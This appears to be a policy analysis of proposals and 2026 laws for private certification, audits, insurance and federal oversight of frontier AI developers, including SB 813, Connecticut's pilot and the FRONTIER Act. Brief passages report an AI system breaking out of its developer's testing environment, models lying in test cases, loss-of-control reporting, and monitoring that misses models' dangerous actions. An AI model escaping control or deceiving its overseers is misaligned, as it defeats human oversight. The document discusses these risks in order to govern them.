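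The exception for gross negligence is narrow. A developer that carelessly skips a sensible test may be negligent, but gross negligence usually means something much worse, such as ignoring an obvious and serious danger. Victims of ordinary carelessness would lose their claim against the developer. They could still sue the person who misused the model, but they would recover damages only if they could find that person and he had money to pay.

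Ball also describes weaker versions of the shield. It could apply only to incidents below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above the limit, the developer might have no protection or a rebuttable presumption, meaning the court would assume it took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A legislature could also use the presumption for every claim, though Ball thinks some developers would then choose not to participate. One practical drawback of a damage limit is that someone neutral would have to estimate the damage before the lawsuit to determine whether the shield applied.

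### Why one bad certifier would cost all its clients

If developers can choose their certifier, they may all choose the most lenient one. Ball tries to prevent this by making a lenient certifier a risky choice. When the commission revokes a certifier's licence, all its clients lose their liability protection, including those that did nothing wrong.

Suppose Companies A and B both hire a certifier known for being lenient. One of B's models then causes a disaster, and the commission finds that the certifier oversaw B poorly and revokes its licence. A loses its shield because of B's model. Careful developers therefore have a reason to avoid lenient certifiers and the clients they attract. The rule is fairer to the public than to A. The shield makes sense only if a competent body has checked the developer's work, and nobody can be sure that a negligent certifier checked any of its clients properly.

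Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. The commission might hesitate even then, because revoking the licence of a certifier that covered most frontier developers would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once. Ball also leaves open whether revocation would remove the shield for harm that had already happened. If it did not, a developer might keep its shield for the disaster that led the commission to revoke its certifier's licence, unless the developer had been grossly negligent or worse.

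### What the shield is worth to a developer

A simple example shows how these incentives might work. All the figures are invented.

Each year, a developer faces a 2% chance of a misuse case that would cost it $400 million and a 0.2% chance of one that would cost it $10 billion. The smaller case adds $8 million to its expected yearly liability and the larger one adds $20 million, for a total of $28 million. A strict certifier would cost $15 million a year, including the safety work it requires, while a lax one would cost $5 million.

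| | Full shield | Shield that stops at $500m |
|---|---|---|
| Expected liability removed | $28m | $8m |
| Gain from strict certification | $13m | Loss of $7m |
| Gain from lax certification | $23m | $3m |

With a full shield, strict certification is worth buying. If the shield gives no protection above $500 million, it no longer covers the $10 billion case, which made up most of its value. The developer would then be better off uncertified than hiring the strict certifier, unless the certificate brought in at least $7 million of extra profit. That could happen, since Ball expects certification to help developers sell to companies in regulated industries.

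The lax certifier is the better buy under either shield as long as it keeps its licence. If revocation removes a full year of protection and the strict certifier has a 5% chance of losing its licence, strict certification under the full shield is worth 95% of $28 million, minus the $15 million cost, or $11.6 million. Lax certification with a 20% chance of revocation is still worth $17.4 million, and it remains the better buy until that chance passes about 41%.

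The threat of revocation would therefore have to be very credible to outweigh a $10 million difference in cost. It would be weaker if clients could quickly find a new certifier. If a client could get a strict certificate within three months for another $15 million, revocation would cost it $22 million instead of $28 million, and the lax certifier would remain the cheaper choice until its chance of revocation reached about 50%.

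The example also assumes that the developer can pay $10 billion. If the developer would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion, the larger case would add only $4 million to its expected liability. The full shield would then be worth $12 million, and strict certification would no longer be worth its cost. A small company with a dangerous model might therefore have the least reason to join.

### Developers choose and pay their judges

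A certifier that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient with them. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, and Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compare certifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, so an agency that gave honest but low ratings could lose business to a more generous competitor.

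Hadfield answered this comparison on The Cognitive Revolution. She said government required issuers to get ratings but did not check how well the rating agencies did their job, and it protected them from liability for their mistakes. In a regulatory market, government would check the certifiers' results and revoke the licences of those that failed. A certifier's competitors would also have a reason to report its cheating to the government.

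Andrew Freedman co-founded Fathom, which promotes Ball's idea. On the same podcast, he said that government must also examine the certifiers' finances, that AI labs shouldn't fund them at the start, and that a certifier must be able to refuse a certificate and stay in business. Its approval would mean little if it had to approve four labs out of five to survive.

Few certifiers of frontier developers could pass that test. Hadfield and Clark admit that competition between regulators may fail where only two or three companies develop a type of AI. Only slightly more companies develop frontier AI. A certifier with two large clients would risk half its income by refusing to certify one of them.

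Ball would require certifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, bar people who recently worked in the industry from certifiers' boards, or limit the proportion of staff with an industry background. These rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but certifiers would still depend on developers' fees. A legislature could have the commission assign certifiers to developers and pay the certifiers from a common levy. But developers could then no longer choose their certifier, and that choice is supposed to make certifiers compete.

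Weil's more basic objection is that to keep certifiers honest, government needs officials who can second-guess technical judgements and resist pressure from powerful companies. If it had such officials, it would have much less need to outsource the work. Hadfield and Clark accept part of this, citing the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Before the crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems, and government inspectors had warned repeatedly that the agency's oversight was inadequate.

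Weil goes a little too far, because checking an audit takes fewer people than doing one. The commission could repeat a sample of each certifier's tests without designing all of them. But those few people would have to be very good, and Ball doubts that Congress would properly fund an AI agency.

Stout makes a related criticism from the free-market side. Certifiers need licences, access to companies' systems and the power to demand information, so in his view the scheme mostly reorganises state oversight around new intermediaries. He would focus on who can use the most dangerous capabilities, perhaps with identity checks like those banks run on new customers. He also worries that a few licensed bodies would slow the spread of defensive AI tools, which he thinks people will need to cope with misuse. His approach still requires someone to decide which capabilities are dangerous and whether a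 developer's checks work.

### A weaker reason to take care

The shield would also change which precautions were worth paying for. Suppose the developer in the invented example could spend $6 million a year on a better system for spotting criminals among its users, which would halve the chance of both misuse cases. Without a shield, the system would reduce expected liability by $14 million, so the developer would buy it. With a full shield, it would save nothing on liability, so the developer would have little financial reason to buy it unless the certifier required it.

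Weil argues that the shield replaces an incentive to reduce risk in any cost-effective way with an incentive to do only what earns the shield. This matters most when a developer discovers a danger that its certifier missed.

Hadfield argues that certifiers would work out what reasonable care requires before anyone gets hurt. Courts do so only after an injury, through long and expensive cases that many victims can't afford to bring. Freedman added that the goal should be fewer injuries, not more successful lawsuits. If certified companies hurt fewer people, the public might be better off even with fewer rights to sue. Nobody yet knows whether certified companies would hurt fewer people, because there is no record of certified frontier developers to compare with uncertified ones.

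Ball doubts that lawsuits deter catastrophes. In an earlier essay, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (Ball, 2025), he wrote that managers tend to put such extreme costs aside. If he is right, a full shield removes little deterrence against the worst disasters, but it removes more in the $400 million case, because managers can imagine that loss and the company can afford it.

Ball's version with a $500 million limit looks odd because it would remove liability for the harms that lawsuits deter best and keep it for those they deter worst. The mismatch is smaller for a very rich developer, which could pay a $10 billion judgment and would want to avoid one. A rebuttable presumption for all claims would preserve more deterrence, because victims could still win with good evidence of carelessness. But developers would value it less, so fewer might join.

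### Opting out, and the loss of government expertise

Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, broadly shares Ball's preference for leaving AI to the market. But he argued in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that the scheme might fail in the most dangerous cases. A company that believes its next model will transform the world may not care about a lawsuit that would take years to resolve. It could leave the scheme and release the model, and the certifier would have no power to stop it.

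Government would need its own experts for such cases. To recognise an exceptionally dangerous model, they would have to study ordinary ones too, duplicating much of the certifiers' work. Leicht fears that if private bodies handled the everyday problems, politicians would lose interest in paying for public expertise, and it would decline. In *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, published in The Dispatch, he concluded that private governance should go ahead only alongside a serious effort to build the government's own abilities.

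Hadfield thinks private certifiers would give officials more information about AI labs. Governments now depend largely on what labs choose to tell them. She expects developers to share more with a certifier bound by a confidentiality contract, and government could require the certifier to hand over its results. Officials would learn a lot about the companies that took part, but nothing about one that had just left.

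Hadfield and Clark's original design avoids the problem by making every company hire a regulator. The FRONTIER Act would require the same of the largest developers. But people who dislike licensing would have reason to object if a developer needed a private regulator's approval to release a model, since that would still be a form of permission.

Leicht also expects national security concerns to cause problems for the scheme. The government might exempt models it considers strategic, leaving only less important ones covered. Or it might require certifiers to protect secrets so strictly that only a few could afford to enter the market, which would weaken the competition Ball's proposal relies on.

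Finally, the scheme depends on tort liability staying high. If a legislature reformed the law so that expected misuse liability in the invented example fell from $28 million to $10 million, nobody would pay $15 million for certification. Supporters of the scheme would then have a reason to oppose sensible reform, and makers of other new technologies, who have no certifiers, would remain subject to the old law. Leicht is right about the incentive, though legislators could respond by lowering the cost of certification or making it compulsory.

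### Insurance instead of a certificate

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, would replace certifiers with insurers. Frontier developers would have to carry liability insurance, as drivers must in nearly every American state, and would get no immunity in return. If a court found a developer liable, the developer's insurer would pay up to the policy limit.

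Supporters of private certifiers often point to Underwriters Laboratories, the private testing body whose mark appears on many electrical goods. Weil thinks its history supports his own proposal. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned down, so they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but the system still works because buyers are usually the people a product might hurt, so they want it to be safe. With AI, the victim may be a stranger to both the developer and the customer, so customers have less reason to demand strict testing.

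In the invented example, an insurer that covered both cases in full would need to charge $28 million a year, plus its expenses and some profit. If the developer bought the $6 million system for spotting criminals, the insurer's expected claims would fall by $14 million, and competition would push it to pass much of that saving on to the developer. An insurer that missed a danger would have to pay the claims, whereas a certifier that missed it might lose its licence but would not have to pay the victims.

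Compulsory insurance would also help with the developer that could pay only $2 billion. A company can ignore damages beyond what it owns, but an insurer whose policy covers those damages has to charge for them. In a blog post, LawAI, as the institute is also known, adds that insurers sometimes encourage precautions that no single customer would pay for. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours' houses, and an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gains from the protection of them all. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers would gain from research that made all their models safer.

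The government's job would also be easier, because it would set the minimum coverage and make sure that insurers had enough money, without having to judge which models were safe. Policies would last a year, and the insurer would reassess the risk if the developer undertook a new frontier training run or decided to release a model's weights.

The main practical objection is that insurers may not know what to charge. Freedman said on The Cognitive Revolution that insurers "absolutely do not know how to price risk here", and that without reliable certifiers they would demand enormous sums. Hadfield noted that insurers of building sites and drug companies rely on detailed safety codes and long records of past claims, which AI lacks. She also doubted that insurers should decide what AI companies must do, since the public would have no say.

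CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a similar problem among businesses that use AI. Their insurers can't see which models these businesses run or whether they have safety controls. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never built a good way to verify their customers' security.

Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses. Insurers charge more when they are unsure of the risk, which would reward developers for making their models easier to assess. They could also hire the same specialists a certifier would, or pay an independent firm to test the models. That answers much of Freedman's objection, because the testers would work for a company that loses money if they are wrong. The cyber example remains a problem, because those insurers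 also had money at stake and still verified little.

Insurance also cannot fully cover the largest disasters. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than any insurer could pay. A disaster of that size would bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer, so the premium would not reflect the full danger. Weil concedes that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would keep public oversight for them and require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, with liability for false ones. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators must after a reactor accident, which would give each developer a reason to care how safely its rivals behaved.

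In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball wrote that a collective scheme like the nuclear industry's might be a long-term solution for catastrophic risks once people understand them better.

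## California's SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot: certifiers become law

In 2026, California and Connecticut passed laws under which the state approves private bodies to assess AI systems, much as Ball had proposed. Both states call these bodies independent verification organizations, or IVOs. Neither state gives developers immunity from lawsuits in return for hiring one. California's bill, SB 813, originally offered broader liability protection than Ball had proposed, but lawmakers removed it in stages before Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026.

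### How SB 813 lost its shield

State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, wrote the bill, and Fathom sponsored it. Under the March 2025 version, California's Attorney General would have approved the certifiers. If an AI system was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, the defendant could have used the certificate to defeat any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis, called this "near total immunity".

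Ball's proposal would have protected only developers, and only when other people misused their models. SB 813 would also have protected businesses that used a certified system carelessly. The committee's staff imagined a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued the company or the developer. The staff added that businesses would have a reason not to look for dangers, because what they found might help a victim prove intent.

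In April 2025, McNerney agreed to reduce the shield to a rebuttable presumption of due care that covered only developers. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes the version before the Senate in January 2026, which had a new state commission approve certifiers. That version also dropped the presumption, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

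The commission was also to write safety standards, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. On August 24, lawmakers removed the commission and its standards from the bill. The Senate gave SB 813 final approval on August 30 by 37 votes to none, though some commentary that month treated it as a failed bill.

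### What an IVO can do in California

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), puts the state's Government Operations Agency in charge of choosing IVOs. An IVO is an auditor that the agency recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. It can assess a system for any company that hires it, but the law gives it no power to demand documents, order repairs or stop a release. No company has to hire an IVO to develop or operate AI in California.

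The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria and application rules, so California may have no IVOs during the law's first year.

When the agency chooses IVOs, it must consider whether they are independent of the companies they assess. An IVO may charge a developer the market rate, but its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't rely on the developer for its operations or management. These rules would stop a developer from paying a bonus for a good report, but an IVO could still go easy on a large client it hopes to keep, which was the main worry about letting developers pay their certifiers.

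Nobody in this scheme has the job of deciding how much risk is acceptable, a decision Hadfield and Clark would have left to government. Under SB 813, an applicant proposes its own tests and methods, and working groups of AI engineers and safety experts help the agency identify existing standards. The signed law does not name any dangers, whereas the 2025 version made each certifier plan for specific ones, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and "model autonomy and exfiltration", which covers a model that acts on its own or leaves its developer's control.

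The public may not learn much either. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding or governance, but it does not have to include what it finds at developers.

All that remains of the shield is one sentence about evidence. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can show the jury its audit, but the jury can still find the developer careless. This may add little to existing law. When the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the original shield in 2025, they pointed out that courts could already consider whether a defendant had followed industry standards.

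### The auditor registry

Newsom signed a companion bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan on the same day. It requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

An audit is covered if it checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor that checks whether a developer is following the safety framework it published under SB 53 would therefore probably have to register, but one that only tests whether a model could help someone make a virus might not.

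A registered auditor can't audit its own work or a company in which it has a financial interest. It can't assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the company for what is being audited, and its staff can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would also have made staff wait 12 months after the audit before taking a job there. Without that wait, staff who hope to be hired later still have a reason to please the company.

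Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the auditor can't punish its employees for doing so. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to fix the problem. Accountants answer mainly to their existing licensing board. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, and the final law lets the agency charge fees to cover its costs.

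The audit report must describe each deficiency, suggest fixes where appropriate, and list anything the auditor could not check. But it goes to the company that paid for it, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

The registry also has few customers so far. As of July 2026, California did not require independent AI audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Legislators had repeatedly added audit requirements to AI bills, including an early draft of SB 53, and then removed them. The committee's staff thought the main obstacle was that nobody had settled who was qualified to do the audits. On that view, AB 1405 removes an excuse for rejecting compulsory audits, even if it does little by itself.

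### Connecticut's pilot

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a smaller pilot, in which the state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs. The provision takes effect on October 1, 2027, and the pilot ends on March 31, 2031.

Under the act, each IVO applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with measurements and targets, and the department decides whether to approve it. This gives IVOs a larger role than in Fathom's description, where the state sets safety goals and IVOs check whether products meet them. The act is still closer to Hadfield and Clark's design than SB 813 is, because a public official has to approve a stated level of risk.

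A certificate is admissible in court only when a private person sues over an injury or property damage, and only if the harm falls within the scope that the state approved. For example, if an IVO had verified a chatbot's protections against self-harm, the developer could not use that certificate to defend itself after the chatbot helped someone break into a bank. Developers also can't use a certificate against the Attorney General or a state agency. A developer that acted recklessly, misled its IVO or ignored a required correction can't use its certificate as a defense at all.

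| | California's SB 813 | Connecticut's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves IVOs | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Number of IVOs | No limit | At most five |
| Dates | In force January 1, 2027; criteria due a year later | October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031 |
| Must developers take part? | No | No |
| Weight in court | Relevant, but does not settle the case | Admissible only in private suits over injury or property damage |
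| What IVOs give the state | Yearly report on their own methods and independence | Yearly report, and data shared with the department |

Connecticut's department can withdraw its approval of an IVO if a model the IVO verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the failure exposes a serious flaw in its methods. This is less severe than Ball's rule, under which every client of a discredited certifier would have lost its legal protection.

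The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it begins. The department will spend part of that time choosing IVOs, which will then need time to conduct audits. The evaluation may show whether companies wanted to take part but is unlikely to show whether verified models hurt fewer people.

Fathom also counts Virginia among the states that have advanced the idea, but the law Governor Abigail Spanberger signed there in 2026 only orders the state's Technology and Science Commission to study IVOs.

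### Supporters and opponents

Fathom has been the main campaigner for these laws, and it had an interest in the outcome. In 2025 it told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that probably only a handful of organisations, including itself, were qualified to become certifiers. Fathom is a non-profit that takes no corporate donations, which answers the suspicion that AI companies are behind the campaign, but it could earn fees from those companies if it became a certifier.

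The idea was much more popular with Connecticut's legislators than with California's lobbyists. An earlier Connecticut bill with nearly the same pilot passed the Senate 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17. David Rutigliano, the senior Republican on the House committee that handled it, praised the bill's "light regulatory touch".

In California, trial lawyers, children's advocates and the Chamber of Commerce all opposed the bill when it contained the original shield. The lawyers and advocates objected to the immunity. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute wrote that a developer could recklessly rush out an unsafe product and still escape liability. The business groups thought the standards were vague and wanted more say for industry. After McNerney dropped the shield, the consumer groups were no longer listed as registered opponents, and several AI safety groups were listed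 as supporters.

Business groups continued to object. In its letter of August 25, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the Business Software Alliance complained that an IVO would not need any minimum experience, recognised accreditation or outside validation of its methods. That is a fair criticism of the statute, although the agency could still add such requirements. The trade association also thought it premature to designate auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit. It preferred that companies assess the impact of their own high-risk systems, which is the kind of advance paperwork that Ball dislikes.

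OpenAI belongs to the Business Software Alliance, but it endorsed both California bills two weeks after the letter, on the day Newsom signed them. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said it would prefer independent assessments under federal law, with common rules on security and access to sensitive information, but that California could help establish those rules in the meantime. He added that OpenAI had not previously supported some of the bills and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. The endorsement came too late to affect the text, but it matters that a likely customer accepted IVOs without getting a shield.

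Anthropic has asked for much more than California passed. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of the most capable models and for the power to block the release of models that fail. The company also proposed public or pooled funding for evaluators, so that they would not depend on any one developer.

### Why would a developer volunteer?

A certificate that serves only as evidence is worth much less to a developer than Ball's shield would have been. In the invented example earlier, a developer faced $28 million a year in expected liability, and a strict certifier charged $15 million. Without a shield, the certificate would have to cut that liability by about 54% to pay for itself. A lax certifier that charged $5 million would need to cut it by only about 18%, but a victim's lawyer could tell the jury about its lax standards. If the strict certificate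 cut liability by 40% and the lax one by 10%, they would save the developer $11.2 million and $2.8 million respectively, in each case less than the certifier's fee.

An audit can also help a plaintiff. A victim's lawyer might obtain a report that identified a danger and recommended a repair, then show that the developer did nothing. A developer that expects a bad report therefore has a good reason not to order one, so the companies that most need an audit may be the least likely to get it.

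The Business Software Alliance expects some pressure in the opposite direction. If courts treat audits as relevant, companies may buy them "defensively", in case a jury wonders why they have none. The association wanted the law to bar using the lack of an audit to prove carelessness, but the signed text does not. How strong this pressure becomes will depend on judges, who have no earlier cases to guide them yet.

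Removing the liability shield answers Weil's objection to Ball's scheme, because a developer that remains liable has a financial reason to fix dangers its certifier missed.

Some companies might seek verification to improve their reputation. Fathom calls it a "trusted seal of approval", though California must publish a statement that its criteria do not amount to an endorsement of any AI system. A hospital choosing between two similar models might still prefer the one that an outsider had examined, but someone using a free chatbot probably won't check whether it was verified.

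Government contracts may be a better incentive. California recently required AI vendors that want state contracts to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Agencies could accept an IVO's assessment as part of that process, although SB 813 does not require them to. Insurers could also charge verified developers less, but neither state requires developers to carry insurance or insurers to offer a discount.

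Other laws may bring IVOs more business than any of these incentives. A 2026 Illinois law requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. SB 813 encourages California's agency to accept work done under similar rules, so one audit might count in both states. Newsom's November recommendations and the FRONTIER Act would add to demand by making outside assessment compulsory.

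## The FRONTIER Act: private verification made compulsory

Illinois was the first state to require large frontier developers to pay for a yearly outside audit, starting January 1, 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. Most of the act closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

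The auditor checks whether the company complied with the part of the act on safety frameworks. It also examines the company's internal controls, such as whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have real authority, and recommends improvements. The company must publish a summary and a copy of the report, but it may redact trade secrets and security details. The state gets the same redacted copy, and the act gives no state body an explicit right to see the rest. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

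The act requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but Bullock thinks such vague terms cannot guarantee a working system, and Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write better ones. Because developers pay their auditors, he expects auditors to compete to cause them the least trouble. He thinks the problem is that a state government lacks the capacity to run a technical audit programme for companies based elsewhere, not that the act was badly drafted. He thinks the federal Commerce Department might manage it.

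### The June draft

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, a month before Pritzker signed. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking ability had persuaded her to support a bill.

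The draft would have moved the Center for AI Standards and Innovation out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, authorised $100 million a year for it, and put it in charge of licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs). Twice a year, an IVO would have checked whether a large developer followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. The blog post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* compared this to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes public companies pay outsiders to check their financial controls.

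In return, for three years, states would have lost the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported that this idea had already brought Trahan significant criticism.

No earlier federal law had used that phrase, so its scope was uncertain. Bullock expected courts to consider a state law's practical effects as well as its stated subject. He cited a Supreme Court decision that struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots might be overridden if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override parts of the Texas act, including its ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He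 worried even more about future state laws, because states have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has.

More than 200 state legislators from both parties and 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause. Bullock called the federal half of the draft the best framework anyone had publicly proposed, but concluded that the draft as a whole would do more harm than good. He would have accepted a narrower trade, in which federal rules on disclosure, audits and incidents replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

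### Three sizes of developer

Seven weeks later, he got something close to that. Obernolte and Trahan dropped the sections on education, the workforce and research, narrowed the preemption clause, and introduced the rest in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), one of those Republicans, Erin Houchin, pointed to that week's news that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment.

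The House sent the bill to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September, and there appears to have been none since. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, though its sponsors could introduce it again.

The bill divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs | What the tier adds |
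|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new or substantially changed model; incident reports |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | A safety framework that the company must follow; a yearly compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use |
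| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Assessment by a licensed IVO at least every six months |

The financial tests use totals from the previous 36 months, so a company with revenue of $1.7 billion a year would exceed the $5 billion threshold.

The incident-reporting rules are broader than California's. A developer would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department once it reasonably believed that someone had gained unauthorised access to a model's weights, or that it had lost control of a model, even if nobody was harmed. The bill does not define "loss of control", but OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, which fell below California's threshold.

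Unlike SB 53, the bill also calls for minimum requirements for safety frameworks. It creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write them.

Most violations would cost up to $1 million, and every day would count as a new violation. A very large developer that refused to hire an IVO for a year could owe $365 million.

### Following a plan and having a good one

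A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its framework, while an adequacy assessment checks whether the framework was enough to keep people safe. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the difference to marking an essay, where a professor can see at a glance whether the student addressed the question but needs much longer to judge the argument.

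xAI's old limit on dishonesty, one lie in every two test cases, shows how far apart the two can be. Had a model lied in 45% of the cases, an honest compliance auditor would have reported that xAI kept its promise. An IVO could have said that the limit was far too lax, at least if it thought a dishonest model made a catastrophe more likely, since catastrophic risk is all that an IVO assesses.

Compliance auditors need no licence, but they must have relevant experience and no financial interest in the developer. An IVO does need a licence, and must show the Under Secretary how it will measure risk and that it is independent of the AI industry. It can demand unredacted records and must examine models the developer uses only internally. It can lose its licence if a model it verified falls short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

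The standard an IVO applies is weaker than it sounds, because a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose an IVO expects $200 billion in benefits from a model and a 1% chance that it will cause a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. These figures are invented, but real ones would also involve a lot of guesswork, and the developer would supply much of the evidence about both benefits and risks.

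ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that developers would do this cost-benefit analysis themselves when deciding whether to release a dangerous model. That is true of the release decision at every tier, but an outsider would at least check a very large developer's precautions against the same standard and report to the government.

The bill also reverses Ball's bargain by leaving developers liable and protecting the IVOs. Someone hurt in a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. This strengthens Weil's complaint that certifiers have less at stake than insurers. Very large developers would still choose and pay their IVOs, and the bill relies on conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly report by Congress's auditors to keep the IVOs honest.

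### After a bad report

If an IVO finds a company's precautions inadequate, the bill sets a timetable.

1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

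None of these steps clearly requires the developer to fix the problem. The bill lists the violations that lead to a fine, such as withholding records, missing a deadline or misrepresenting the findings, but rejecting the IVO's advice is not one of them.

The Under Secretary might be able to fill this gap, because the bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But the phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing IVOs, so a developer could argue that it concerns the IVO's failings, not the developer's. Bullock found a similar gap in the June draft and warned that courts have become sceptical of agencies that stretch general powers of this kind. He wanted a clear penalty in the statute. Trahan's office said it might be willing to add one, but the July text mostly adds deadlines.

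An IVO might find that a developer's monitoring software misses most of the dangerous actions its internal models take. It recommends a replacement within a month, but the company promises one next year and keeps running the models. The IVO says this is inadequate, and the public reads a summary. Some customers may leave, and if a model later hurts someone, the IVO's findings would help the victim's lawyer. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to see whether anything has changed.

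### The power to stop a model

An IVO that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could also act on such a risk without a referral, against a frontier developer in any tier.

A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if there was no time. A final order would require a written finding, last 90 days, and be renewable only with a new finding. A company that ignored an order could owe $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

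The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. But no court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary had issued a final one. A developer might therefore lose the use of a model for six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence, and for a new release that delay would be expensive.

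This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause responds to a real problem. In June, the administration improvised by using export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5. An official might still get around the clause by giving a different reason for a restriction.

The bill provides weaker early warning of dangers from smaller developers. Only IVOs have a duty to refer a danger to the Secretary, and only very large developers must hire one. A smaller developer would report an incident to the Under Secretary, who would have to review the report but would not be required to pass it on. The bill does not require the Secretary to act on any warning.

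### Companies and models that escape

A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter either upper tier. King, who supports the bill, points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue and still stay out of the top tier.

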